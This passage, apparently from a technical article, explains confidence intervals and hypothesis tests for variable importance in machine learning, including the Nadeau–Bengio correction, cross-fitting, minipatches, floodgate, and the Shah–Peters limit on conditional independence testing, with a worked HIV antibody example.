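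An interval for a single fixed model leaves out the variation between training samples, which is large when predictors are correlated. Suppose the analyst fits a linear regression to 500 rows of the running example. The coefficients of X1 and X2 each have a standard error of about 0.10, and when one is too high the other is usually too low. This alone makes the permutation importance of X1, which is about 2, vary between training samples with a standard deviation of about 0.38. Evaluating a typical fitted model on 500 fresh rows adds a standard error of only about 0.15, so the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about X1. For X3, which no other predictor can replace, training contributes about 0.05 and evaluation about 0.07, so the interval leaves out a smaller part of the uncertainty.

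To estimate learner-PFI, Molnar and colleagues refit the model m times on different training rows, compute the importance on the left-out rows each time, and average the m scores. If every refit used fresh data, the variance of that average would be the variance of the scores divided by m. Most researchers have only one data set, though, and have to split it repeatedly. The training sets then share many rows, so the scores are more alike than independent scores would be, and dividing by m underestimates the variance of the average.

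Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 for the same problem in estimates of prediction error, and Molnar and colleagues adopt it:

variance of the average = (1/m + c) × variance of the m scores, where c = test rows / training rows

With 15 random splits that each use 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing, the factor is 1/15, or 0.067, without the correction and 1/15 + 1/4, or 0.317, with it. The correction makes the variance 4.75 times as large and the standard error about 2.2 times as large. If the 15 scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval would widen from ±0.055 to ±0.121 (using the t-distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, which allows for having only 15 scores). The corrected factor never falls below 1/4, however many splits the analyst makes, which is reasonable because new splits of the same data don't add new patients.

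Molnar and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with 15 refits per interval, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the learner-PFI when the true equation was linear and the data had 1,000 rows. *Subsampling*, unlike the bootstrap, draws the training rows without replacement.

| Algorithm | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected | Fresh data each time |
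|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 25% | 68% | 21% | 60% | 95% |
| Decision tree | 42% | 90% | 34% | 81% | 95% |
| Random forest | 42% | 90% | 38% | 86% | 95% |

The uncorrected intervals are useless. The corrected ones are much better, but for the linear model they still miss their target about a third of the time. The correction assumes that the similarity between two refits depends only on how many rows they share, not on which rows. Molnar and colleagues say this assumption is usually wrong and call a proper estimate of the variance an open issue. One promising alternative, based on nested cross-validation, can take up to 1,000 times as much computing.

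They recommend about 15 refits. With fewer than 10, the intervals were wide and the average scores unstable, while beyond about 20 the intervals barely narrowed and their coverage got worse. They prefer the bootstrap when caution matters. It needs care if the algorithm also tunes its settings on internal splits, because the bootstrap duplicates rows, and copies of one row can end up in both the training and validation parts.

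In an example with real data, a random forest predicts heart disease from the records of 918 patients. With conditional permutation importance, only the slope of an ECG segment and the type of chest pain had intervals that excluded zero, both in the single forest and in the average over 15 refits. Below those two, the single forest ranked cholesterol and the resting ECG high, while the average ranked sex and another ECG measurement next. A researcher with only the single forest might have read too much into cholesterol's rank.

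Missing values are a further source of error. Analysts often fill each gap with one guess and treat the guess as data. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* compares this with *multiple imputation*, which fills the gaps several times with different plausible values and adds the variation between the versions to the variance. In simulations that removed up to 40% of the values in half or all of the predictors, only multiple imputation came close to the intended coverage in most cases. The simplest method, replacing each gap with the predictor's average, did especially badly, and its intervals for permutation importance with boosted trees became narrower as more data went missing.

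The same paper removed 40% of the values from a complete data set of 1,599 wines. Filling the gaps with averages raised the squared error of the quality predictions only from 0.41 to 0.48, but it drastically lowered the importance of alcohol, the strongest predictor.

### Intervals and p-values for random forests

Random forests have had their own methods for longer. Altmann and colleagues proposed one in *Permutation importance* (2010), prompted by the finding that forests' importance scores are biased toward categorical predictors with many categories. As Ewald and colleagues describe it, the analyst shuffles the outcome instead of a predictor, retrains the forest and computes all the importance scores, then repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any relation between the outcome and the predictors, so these scores show what each predictor gets by chance. The p-value measures how unusual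 the original score is among them. Bias toward a predictor tends to appear in the shuffled runs too, so the comparison largely removes it.

Shuffling the outcome produces p-values but no intervals, and it requires a new forest for every shuffle. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01 if the analyst counts the original run, which is too coarse for screening thousands of genes. Shuffling also removes the outcome's association with all the predictors at once. In the running example, a forest that used X2 as a substitute for X1 would probably give X2 a small p-value, because X1 is also unrelated to the shuffled outcome.

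Ishwaran and Lu (2018) set out to provide intervals in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance*. The standard bootstrap, which would draw samples of the patients, grow a forest on each and measure how much the scores vary, fails because a forest already draws a bootstrap sample for every tree. If a patient appears three times in the outer sample, two copies might be used to grow a tree and the third to test it, so the tree is tested on data that was also used to grow it. A tree normally leaves out about 36.8% of the patients, but only 16.4% are truly left out after both draws.

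One of their solutions keeps the bootstrap but tests each tree only on that 16.4%, with duplicates removed. The other is *subsampling*. The analyst draws a small set of b rows without replacement, which avoids duplicates, then grows a forest on it and records the importance scores. After doing this 100 times, the analyst multiplies the variance of the scores by b/n. This converts it from a sample of size b to the full sample of size n, because variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rows. A variant called the *delete-d jackknife* measures the spread around the full-data score instead of the average of the subsample scores. This makes the variance larger whenever forests grown on subsamples give systematically different scores from the full one.

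Ishwaran and Lu compared the three methods on 12 simulated regression problems, each with 250 rows and 20 predictors. With subsamples of about 16 rows, plain subsampling underestimated the variance for strong predictors, and the jackknife did much better. The modified bootstrap was the most accurate but took hundreds of times as long. With subsamples of about 63 rows, both faster methods were more accurate than the bootstrap. At that size, nominal 90% intervals had an average coverage of 92% for subsampling and 97% for each of the other methods. All three methods gave intervals that were too wide for weak predictors, which Ishwaran and Lu consider a good feature because it makes noise less likely to be mistaken for a finding.

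These results are better than those for the corrected intervals above, but the test was easier in one respect, because all the predictors in the regression problems were independent. Two of the ten classification problems had predictors with a correlation of 0.75, and the overall conclusions for classification were similar. The intervals account for retraining, since a new forest is grown on every subsample. Their target is the score that a random forest would converge to with unlimited rows and trees, which may differ for another algorithm.

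Ishwaran and Lu also analyzed 2,231 patients with systolic heart failure, of whom 742 died over an average follow-up of five years. Among 39 variables, the three with the highest scores were blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function), exercise time and peak oxygen uptake, and their 95% intervals were well away from zero. Sex had a moderate score, but its interval also excluded zero. Ishwaran and Lu found this especially interesting because sex is often underappreciated as a predictor of heart failure.

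### What the software offers

Most software for importance scores works on a single trained model and gives no intervals. The xplainfi package from Burk and colleagues supports inference for both a fixed model and a learner. For a fixed model, it can run tests on the losses of individual test rows. For a learner, it retrains the model on repeated splits and applies the Nadeau–Bengio correction. It prints a warning if the user requests corrected intervals with fewer than 10 bootstrap or subsampling rounds. It also offers uncorrected intervals, labeled "raw", for comparison, but Burk and colleagues state that these are not valid for inference.

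Burk and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected intervals still have imperfect coverage, assume normally distributed scores, and have been evaluated mainly for permutation importance. The package lets users apply the correction to the other measures, including leave-out importance, but Burk and colleagues label that use experimental. They decided against adding more kinds of interval because too few studies have checked their coverage. This seems right, given how badly the uncorrected intervals performed despite looking reasonable.

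One of their demonstrations closely resembles the running example. The outcome is 2 x1 + x3 plus noise, and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect of its own. They fitted boosted trees on 10 random splits of 5,000 rows and measured importance as the drop in the share of variance explained. The score was 1.62 for x1 and 0.001 for x2. The corrected 95% interval for x2 was 0.0005 to 0.0017, which excludes zero, with a p-value of 0.004. The boosted trees may well rely slightly on x2, since they can pick up a little of x1's signal through it, but it would be wrong to take this result as evidence that x2 adds information about the outcome.

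## How can an interval describe the population rather than one model?

The interval for x2 excluded zero because it described the boosted trees, which used x2 slightly. An interval for the population needs a target that stays the same when the algorithm changes. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) defines such a target and shows how to build an interval for it from machine-learning models.

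### From a predictiveness measure to an interval

The analyst first chooses a *predictiveness measure*, a number that is higher when a function predicts better in the population. Williamson and colleagues consider four: the share of the outcome's variance that the function explains (R²), a similar share for cross-entropy, classification accuracy, and the *AUC*, which is the probability that a random person with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a random person without it. The population importance of a variable, or a group of variables, is the best possible score with all the predictors minus the best possible score without that variable or group.

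Under squared error, this is the leave-out importance from the running example, which is 0.19 for X1 and 0.36 for X3. Dividing both by the variance of Y gives the R² versions, 0.08 and 0.15.

Nobody knows the best functions, so the analyst fits models in their place. With squared error the steps are:

1. Divide the n rows at random into folds, for example five.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, fit one model with all the predictors and another without Xj, using whichever algorithm predicts best.
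3. For each row in the fold set aside, subtract the full model's squared error from the reduced model's. The result is the row's *loss contrast*.
4. Repeat this for each of the other folds and average the n contrasts to get the estimate.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the contrasts by √n to get the standard error, and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

Rotating the folds like this is called *cross-fitting*. Step 5 relies on the *influence function*, which measures how far each row moves the estimate away from the truth. The estimate's error is approximately the average of the n influences, so the usual standard error of an average applies. Under squared error, a row's influence is its loss contrast minus the true importance. Under R², the influence has an extra term because the analyst must also estimate the variance of the outcome.

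Step 5 looks too simple because it treats the fitted models as if they were the best possible functions and ignores that another sample would have produced different models. For permutation importance, ignoring this left out most of the uncertainty about X1.

### Why errors in the fitted models matter so little

Write f0 for the best function under squared error and f for a model fitted on other rows. Then:

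E[ (Y − f)² ] = E[ (Y − f0)² ] + E[ (f − f0)² ]

To derive this, we split the error Y − f into (Y − f0) + (f0 − f) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because Y − f0 has mean zero at every combination of predictor values and f0 − f depends only on those values. So a model's excess loss is the square of its typical distance from the best function. The model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3 is typically 0.18 away from the best function, so its excess loss is 0.18² ≈ 0.032. Halving the distance would cut the excess loss to 0.008.

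Other measures behave in much the same way. The best function minimizes the loss, and the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in fitting that function hardly changes the loss. Statisticians say that the fitting error enters only at *second order*.

Permutation importance lacks this protection because it is not a difference between two minimum losses. In a linear regression on 500 rows, an ordinary error in the coefficients raises the expected squared error only from 1 to about 1.002, but it can change the permutation importance of X1 by 0.38.

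The excess loss still has to be small compared with the standard error, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). If the typical distance from the best function shrinks like n^(−a), the excess loss shrinks like n^(−2a). It becomes negligible only if 2a is greater than 1/2, so the distance must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). At exactly that rate, the bias could remain a fixed fraction of the standard error however large the sample. At a slower rate, the bias would outgrow the standard error, and coverage would eventually fall to zero unless the errors of the two models happened to cancel.

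A linear regression of the right form converges at n^(−1/2), which is easily fast enough. In the running example, with 1,000 rows and five folds, the full and reduced regressions each have an excess loss of about 0.005. These losses nearly cancel, while the standard error for X1 is 0.029.

Flexible algorithms converge more slowly. Charles Stone showed that the best rate any method can guarantee for a function of p predictors with s derivatives is n^(−s/(2s + p)). This is faster than n^(−1/4) only if s is greater than p/2. With 20 predictors, the function would need more than ten derivatives or some simplifying structure, such as dependence on only a few of the predictors. This condition seems to me the weakest point of the method, because the analyst can't confirm from the data that it holds.

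Accuracy and AUC need a further condition. For accuracy, the condition is that not too many people have a true probability very close to 1/2, where a tiny error flips the classification.

Cross-fitting matters because a flexible model can partly memorize its training rows. Without cross-fitting, the theory holds only for algorithms of limited flexibility. Williamson and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome with two relevant predictors, using 1,000 data sets at each sample size from 100 to 4,000. They tried a correctly specified regression, a smooth additive model, random forests, and the *Super Learner*, a weighted blend of several algorithms. With five-fold cross-fitting, the coverage of the 95% intervals rose to about 95% for all four as the samples grew. Without cross-fitting, coverage did not reach 95% for the forests or the Super Learner. Adding many irrelevant predictors increased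 the bias and lowered the coverage in small samples, but both effects faded as the samples grew.

Estimates that contain machine-learned parts usually need a correction for bias, but the R² version does not. Williamson and colleagues show that the same is true of a large class of measures. Some others do need a correction, for example when the score is the average outcome patients would have if a rule chose their treatment. The analyst then has to model the outcome under each treatment and the probability of receiving it, and add the average of the estimated influences to the raw estimate.

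### How wide the intervals are

The running example shows how much uncertainty remains even if the analyst knows the best functions. Let U = X1 − 0.9 X2, the part of X1 that X2 can't replace, which has variance 0.19. Without X1, the best prediction misses by U plus the noise, so a row's loss contrast is:

(U + noise)² − noise² = U² + 2 × U × noise

The mean of this contrast is 0.19. Its two terms are uncorrelated, with variances 2 × 0.19² = 0.072 and 4 × 0.19 = 0.76, which sum to 0.832. The same calculation for X3 uses 0.36 in place of 0.19. If the estimates were exactly right, the intervals would be:

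| Predictor | Importance | Variance of the contrast | 95% interval, n = 100 | 95% interval, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.19 | 0.832 | 0.01 to 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| X3 | 0.36 | 1.699 | 0.10 to 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.44 |

X2 is missing from the table because its contrast is zero in every row, and the usual interval breaks down at zero importance.

Most of the variance for X1 comes from the term that contains the noise, and a better algorithm can't remove it. Dropping X1 makes the prediction worse in only about 57% of rows. In the rest, the noise happens to make the prediction without X1 closer, so measuring the average benefit of X1 takes many rows.

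### Splitting the data once

In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), Jing Lei and colleagues proposed an older method that drops the population target in exchange for a stronger guarantee. The analyst fits a model on one half of the data, refits it without Xj on the same half, and computes the difference between the two models' prediction errors for each row of the other half.

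*LOCO* (Tibshirani, 2018), a set of slides by one of the method's inventors, describes a version that targets the *median* contrast in absolute error. Each new row's contrast has an even chance of falling above the median, so the number above it is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 100 rows, the range from the 40th smallest contrast to the 61st contains the median in at least 96% of samples. This guarantee is exact for any sample size and any distribution of the data, however bad the models are.

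Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell define both a mean and a median target in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016), and find that inference for the median needs weaker assumptions. But the median can miss effects an analyst cares about. If a predictor matters greatly for 5% of patients and not at all for the rest, its median contrast is about zero.

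The main drawback is that the interval describes two particular models, each fitted on half of the data. Tibshirani calls this the "ugly" part of the method. He would rather know how important the variable is to the algorithm across training samples, but the interval need not be centered on that value, even in large samples. Repeating the split doesn't solve this, because every split changes the target. He listed finding an assumption-free interval for the average target as an open problem.

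The results also depend on the algorithm. One of his examples has 200 rows and 500 predictors, of which only the first five have any effect. The lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, selected 21 predictors, including all five. A random forest produced a list of 20 that included only three of the five.

Splitting also widens the interval, because only 500 of the 1,000 rows in the running example are left for evaluation. Even with the best functions, the usual interval for the mean contrast of X1 would be 0.11 to 0.27 instead of 0.13 to 0.25.

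### Thousands of small models

Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, avoid both splitting and refitting. They train thousands of small models, each on a *minipatch*, a random subset of the rows and predictors. To predict a row, they average the predictions of the models that did not train on it. To predict the row without Xj, they average only those models that also did not use Xj. The difference between the two predictions' errors is the row's contrast, and the interval is computed as in step 5.

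Once the small models are fitted, the intervals for all the predictors take almost no further computation. In a test with 500 rows, 200 predictors and a numerical outcome, minipatches of decision trees took 24 seconds. Random forests took 739 seconds with data splitting and 691 with the method of Williamson and colleagues. With ridge regression, which is quick to refit, all three methods took between 20 and 25 seconds.

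The theory requires the number of rows in each minipatch to grow more slowly than √n, and it requires enough minipatches to average out the random selection. It also assumes that predictions from different minipatches differ by a bounded amount, but not that the models approach the best function. In simulations, Gan and colleagues found coverage near 90% for nominal 90% intervals on an irrelevant predictor, but they used only 50 data sets per setting, too few to reliably distinguish 90% from about 82%.

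The target is the importance of a predictor to this average of small models, and it depends on the size of the minipatches. In the running example, suppose every small model is the best possible one for the predictors it receives:

| Target | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population leave-out importance | 0.19 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Minipatches with two predictors each | 0.129 | −0.061 | 0.299 |
| Minipatches with one predictor each | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.073 |

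With two predictors in each minipatch, X2 has negative importance because the average predicts better without the models that contain X2. With one predictor in each, X1 moves ahead of X3. More rows would not change any of these values.

Gan and colleagues derive a formula for this target in linear models with many independent predictors. If each minipatch contains a small share γ of the predictors, the target is approximately 2γ times the difference between the predictor's squared coefficient and the average squared coefficient of the others. The population importance is the squared coefficient. In their simulations, each minipatch had about 14 of the 200 predictors, so γ was 0.07 and the target included only about a seventh of the squared coefficient. They suggest that this shrinkage is why their intervals are sometimes much narrower than those from data splitting. Comparing the widths directly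 is misleading because a narrow interval around a shrunken target is not more informative.

When only a few predictors matter, most random minipatches miss them and the average predicts badly. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) addresses this by training minipatches in several rounds and, after each round, sampling predictors more often if they had high importance. The final interval describes the last round's average. The reduced model keeps the sampling probabilities that the full procedure learned, so it does not show what would have happened if Xj had never been available.

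Cheng and Zheng prove that the intervals have the right coverage in large samples, but the proof requires the number of rows to grow faster than m^(8(T − 1)), where m is the number of predictors in a minipatch and T is the number of rounds. With their settings of m = 15 and T = 5, that is 15^32, or about 10^37. They tested the method on samples of 200 to 2,000 rows, so the evidence that it works at realistic sizes comes from the simulations. Across 100 data sets per setting, nominal 90% intervals had about the right coverage in most settings. The exceptions mostly disappeared after they adjusted for error in the simulated target.

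In the simulations, the intervals were often narrower than those from data splitting, even where both had similar centers, and the adaptive average often predicted better than a single model trained on all the rows. In data on 507 brain samples and 86 genes, it predicted cognition scores with roughly 20–30% less error than the other leave-out methods. It selected the same two genes in all ten random splits of the data.

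### When the fitted-model target approaches the population target

The squared-error identity also explains the gap between the two leave-out targets. Apply it to the reduced model f−j and its best version f0,−j, then apply it to the full model, and subtract. The result is the formula of Zhao and Williamson, written with squared distances in place of excess losses:

fitted-model importance − population importance = E[ (f−j − f0,−j)² ] − E[ (f − f0)² ]

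Suppose the full model is 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3 and the reduced model is the best one without X1. The fitted-model importance of X1 is 0.19 − 0.032 = 0.158, where 0.19 is its population importance. With 1,000 evaluation rows, the 95% interval extends 0.036 either side of the estimate. It contains 0.158 in 95% of samples but 0.19 in only about 58%. With 10,000 rows, it would almost never contain 0.19.

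Zhao and Williamson's alignment theorem shows that the gap shrinks faster than the standard error if both models approach their best versions faster than n^(−1/4). If the loss contrasts also converge, each method's own conditions hold, and the contrast keeps some variance in large samples, the minipatch estimate has the same large-sample distribution as the estimate of Williamson and colleagues, and its interval also covers the population importance.

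These conditions are hard to satisfy together. A minipatch with few predictors generally can't approach the best function, as the running example shows. The minipatch theory also requires the error to change at most in proportion to the change in the prediction. Absolute error meets this condition, but squared error does so only if the outcome and predictions are bounded. The population theory requires a smooth loss, which rules out absolute error. The theorem is therefore easiest to apply to bounded outcomes, such as yes-or-no ones.

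Zhao and Williamson tested both methods in the simulation with 1,000 rows and 60 predictors, where the population importance was 0.071. The table gives results for nominal 95% intervals over 200 data sets. "Half-width" is 1.96 times the average standard error. For minipatches, the table uses the strongest of the three forests they tried.

| Method | Algorithm | Average estimate | Half-width | Coverage of population importance | Coverage of fitted-model importance |
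|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minipatch | Logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.010 | 92% | 91.5% |
| Minipatch | Linear regression | 0.059 | 0.015 | 58.5% | 86.5% |
| Minipatch | Random forest | 0.054 | 0.008 | 8% | 11% |
| Population | Logistic regression | 0.072 | 0.022 | 88% | 87.5% |
| Population | Linear regression | 0.062 | 0.047 | 90% | 91% |
| Population | Random forest | 0.059 | 0.014 | 57.5% | 68.5% |

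With logistic regression, which has the right form here, the methods agree and both have coverage fairly close to 95%. With linear regression, the population method's estimate is too low by 0.009, but its interval is wide enough to contain the true value 90% of the time.

The random forest results are worse, and more relevant to practice. With a default forest, the population method's "95%" interval missed the population importance in more than 40% of samples. The theory guarantees coverage only if the forest converges fast enough, and with 1,000 rows and 58 irrelevant predictors it was too far from the best function. I would therefore compare several algorithms by their cross-validated loss and use the best one or a blend, as Williamson and colleagues do. A better loss makes the interval more credible but doesn't prove that the bias is negligible.

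The intervals from the minipatch forests rarely covered even the fitted-model importance. One possible reason is that each minipatch contained 80% of the rows, whereas the theory of Gan and colleagues calls for far fewer. Another is that Zhao and Williamson compared all the intervals for each algorithm with a single reference value, although the true target varies slightly between data sets.

The widths in the table are not directly comparable, because the population method scored the full and reduced models on separate halves of the data. This split guards against the breakdown at zero importance, but the noise in the two losses no longer cancels. In the running example with 1,000 rows, the split would widen the interval for X1 from 0.13–0.25 to about 0.00–0.38, slightly wider than the ordinary interval from 100 rows.

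### Shapley importance and a guaranteed lower bound

The same reasoning extends to Shapley importance, because it is an average of differences between two best scores. Brian Williamson and Jean Feng worked out the intervals in 2020. They fit models for a random sample of predictor subsets rather than for every subset, and they increase the number sampled in proportion to the number of rows. Their standard error includes the extra variation from this sampling.

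If the best functions were known, the 95% intervals for Shapley importance in the running example with 1,000 rows would be 0.50 to 0.69 for X1 and 0.33 to 0.48 for X2. The usual interval works for X2 because its Shapley importance is not zero, even though X2 adds nothing to the prediction from X1 and X3. Williamson and colleagues present Shapley importance as one option for correlated predictors, but warn that it makes the analysis considerably more complex.

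*Floodgate*, which Lu Zhang and Lucas Janson introduced in 2020, replaces the condition on the fitted model with a requirement that the analyst know how Xj is distributed given the other predictors. Any working model, however poor, then yields a valid lower confidence bound on the population leave-out importance under squared error.

To see why, take a working model and subtract from each prediction its average over the values that Xj might have taken, given the other predictors. The remainder, D, is the part of the prediction that depends on Xj itself. Because D averages to zero once the other predictors are known, it can only be related to the part of Y that the other predictors can't explain. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the average product of two quantities can be, then gives:

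population importance ≥ ( E[Y × D] )² / E[D²]

The two averages are easy to estimate on rows that did not train the working model. In the running example, the working model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3 gives D = 0.6 U and a bound for X1 of 0.114² / 0.0684 = 0.19, which equals the population importance. The bound is exact even though the weights are wrong, because rescaling D does not change it. A working model that used the cube of X1 instead of X1 would give a bound of 0.07, which is valid but loose. A model that ignored X1 would give no information about its importance.

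Because floodgate provides only a lower bound, it can't show that a variable is unimportant. It also assumes that the distribution of Xj is known, which is realistic when an experimenter assigned Xj at random, but in observational data that distribution usually has to be estimated too. Gan and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to verify. In their simulations, floodgate was also much worse than minipatches at separating relevant predictors from irrelevant ones, although the methods they compared were testing different hypotheses.

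### Which parts of HIV determine whether an antibody works?

VRC01 is an antibody that neutralizes many variants of HIV-1. Two randomized trials tested whether it prevents infection and estimated 75.4% efficacy against the viruses most sensitive to it. The researchers also planned to study how efficacy depends on the virus's envelope protein, but the protein has thousands of features, so they first needed to shortlist which ones to study.

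Williamson and colleagues analyzed the laboratory data on 611 viruses that Zhao and Williamson later reanalyzed, using 13 groups of features. The outcome was whether a low concentration of VRC01 neutralized half of the virus. They used the Super Learner with cross-fitting and scored the full and reduced models on separate rows. They measured how much each group added to a model containing only the virus's geographic region. This is closer to a predictor's value when used alone than to leave-out importance.

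Five groups stood out on both accuracy and AUC. The table gives the one-sided p-values for AUC and what they imply about the intervals. For example, if an estimate is 5.7 standard errors above zero, its 95% interval extends about 35% of the estimate (1.96/5.7) on either side.

| Group of sites on the envelope protein | p-value | Standard errors above zero | 95% interval, relative to the estimate |
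|---|---|---|---|
| Where the virus attaches to the CD4 receptor on human cells | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.7 | ±35% |
| Where VRC01 binds (its "footprint") | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 | ±35% |
| Sites with enough exposed surface | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 | ±38% |
| Sites that vary together with the footprint | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 | ±44% |
| Sites where sugars attach | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 | ±45% |

All five p-values are far below 0.0038, the threshold after allowing for 13 tests. The result for the CD4 sites agrees with laboratory experiments in which changes at those sites altered the virus's sensitivity to VRC01. The sites that vary with the footprint are harder to interpret, because importance relative to geography can't show whether they affect neutralization themselves or predict it only because they carry information about the footprint, as X2 does about X1. The sizes of the estimates and p-values depended heavily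 on whether the measure was accuracy or AUC, although the top groups did not change much. Williamson and colleagues suggested giving the five groups priority in the trial analysis, but recommended analyzing all the groups in secondary analyses.

In a later analysis of these viruses, Zhao and Williamson asked the stricter question of what the model loses when one group is missing and the others remain. Both of their methods ranked the footprint, the CD4 sites and the exposed sites highest. The minipatch intervals were generally narrower than the population ones, and more of them excluded zero.

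Overlap between the groups makes the minipatch results harder to interpret. In a simulation with 2,000 rows and 14 overlapping groups, three groups shared relevant features, and the minipatch method gave all three an average importance of 0.080. Any minipatch that excluded one of the three also had to exclude the other two, so the method measured the loss of all three at once. The population method's averages for these groups were between 0.052 and 0.054.

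Zhao and Williamson also examined individual features within the footprint. Many of these features had population intervals that included zero, even though the footprint as a whole ranked among the most important groups. This is expected when correlated features can replace one another. They found the group results more stable and easier to interpret than separate results for each feature.

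## Why is it hard to test whether a variable has no importance?

Many of the single features in the HIV analysis had intervals that included zero. The natural next step is to test whether a feature's importance is exactly zero, but that is where the usual interval breaks down. Suppose that Xj adds nothing to the other predictors. The best function without Xj is then the same as the best function with it, so f0,−j = f0, and every row's loss contrast is

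(Y − f0,−j)² − (Y − f0)² = 0

The contrasts have a standard deviation of zero, which leaves the normal approximation with no spread to work with. Statisticians call this *degeneracy*.

Fitted models never coincide exactly, so in real data the contrasts are small but not zero. They then consist entirely of fitting errors, which the theory behind the interval treats as negligible. In a linear model with the running example's predictors, the population importance of X2 is 0.19 b², where b is its coefficient. If b is zero, the estimate of b from n rows has a standard error of about 1/√(0.19n). The square of that estimate shrinks like 1/n, can't be negative and isn't normally distributed.

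Williamson and colleagues warn that a test based on such contrasts may have an error rate that either tends to zero or is not controlled, depending on how fast the estimate and its standard error shrink. For linear regression with five-fold cross-fitting, a large-sample calculation shows that a one-sided 5% test of X2 rejects in fewer than one sample in a thousand. About 18% of the two-sided "95%" intervals lie entirely below zero, even though importance cannot be negative. An algorithm that fits worse without X2 than with it would produce the opposite error, because the reduced model's excess loss would be mistaken for importance.

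The ordinary t-test for a regression coefficient avoids the problem because it tests b rather than b², but the analyst must know the form of the equation. With flexible algorithms, the fitting errors generally shrink more slowly than 1/n, so Williamson and colleagues don't expect a similar solution.

### Putting the variance back

Williamson and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the full and reduced models on separate halves of the rows, as they did in the HIV analysis. Even if the two models are identical, their average losses now differ by chance, so the normal approximation works again. With R², it still fails if all the predictors together have no predictive value. Splitting the rows also widens the interval, as described earlier. With 1,000 rows, the standard error for X1 rises from 0.029 to 0.098, and a one-sided 5% test detects X1 in only 61% of samples. The test needs about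 1,650 rows for 80% power, whereas the ordinary contrasts would need about 140 if their normal approximation were reliable at zero importance.

Importance can't be negative, so a one-sided test is appropriate here. Checking instead whether the two-sided 95% interval excludes zero lowers the power for X1 from 61% to 49%.

Dai, Shen and Pan score both models on the same rows and add random noise to the contrasts so that their variance can't vanish. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval by c/√n. According to Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (*Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, 2025), any constant c works in theory, and in practice Verdinelli and Wasserman base c on the spread of the outcome.

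The table compares how often each one-sided 5% test would reject with 1,000 rows if the analyst knew the best functions. It includes an extra predictor that is independent of the others and has a coefficient of 0.2 and an importance of 0.04. The added noise has a standard deviation of 1, and c is the standard deviation of Y.

| Repair | X1 (importance 0.19) | Weak predictor (0.04) | X2 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
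| Separate halves | 61% | 11% | 5% |
| Added noise | over 99% | 32% | 5% |
| Widened interval | over 99% | 1% | about 0% |

Less noise would give more power, but the noise has to be much larger than the difference between the two models' fitting errors, and nobody knows how large that difference is. The p-value also depends on the particular noise drawn and the particular split into halves. The widened interval doesn't have this randomness, but it is so conservative that it almost never detects the weak predictor.

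In a simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues with 100 predictors and a linear equation, the method with separate halves had little power. It was also the only method that failed to keep false positives at 5% unless the sample was large.

### No test works for every distribution

In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved a limit that applies to every statistic, whereas degeneracy affects one kind of estimate and might be avoided with a better statistic. Their null hypothesis is conditional independence, meaning that Xj carries no further information about the outcome once the other predictors are known. This is exactly what zero importance means under the minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues.

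Suppose that the variables are continuous and that a test rejects in at most 5% of samples for *every* distribution in which the null is true. Then it also rejects in at most 5% of samples for every distribution in which the null is false, so it has no more power than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. This holds at any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

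The proof works by hiding one variable inside another. Suppose a test often detects X1 in the running example. In a row where X1 is 0.83 and X2 is 0.5271, we can write the digits of X1 far down the decimal expansion of X2, which becomes 0.5271000083. We do the same in every row, rounding X1 to a few digits first. The data have hardly changed, so the test still rejects about as often. But the new X2 contains the digits of X1, so X1 now adds nothing and the null is true. A valid test may reject in only 5% of such samples, so it can't reject much more often in the original ones. Shah and Peters add a little noise to keep the variables continuous, and they place the digits far enough down to show that the rejection rate in the original samples can't exceed 5% at all.

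A dependent distribution need not be close to any independent one. Shah and Peters give an example that differs from each independent distribution by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. Testing is hard because a valid test has to limit false positives under all the independent distributions at once.

Under squared error, zero importance requires only that Xj doesn't change the *average* outcome once the other predictors are known. This null hypothesis includes every case of conditional independence, along with other cases, so the same theorem applies to any test that is valid for all of it.

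The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary independence, which an analyst can test by shuffling one variable to see what chance alone produces. It also doesn't apply when the other predictors take only a few values, because the analyst can test within each group of observations that share the same values. In all other cases, a useful test must exclude some distributions by assumption. Excluding the ones in the proof is easy to defend, because real blood test results don't encode the result of another test in their ninth decimal place. But the analyst still has to choose assumptions that suit the data.

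Shah and Peters propose making assumptions about how well the variables can be predicted. In their *generalised covariance measure*, the analyst predicts both Xj and the outcome from the other predictors, multiplies the two errors in each row, and tests whether the products average zero. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n. For X2, the products have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.44, so there is no degeneracy. With 1,000 rows, the test would detect the weak predictor from the table almost every time. However, it can miss an association that changes sign. In the earlier example of two coins that must land differently, the products average zero for each coin.

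### Knowing how the predictors behave

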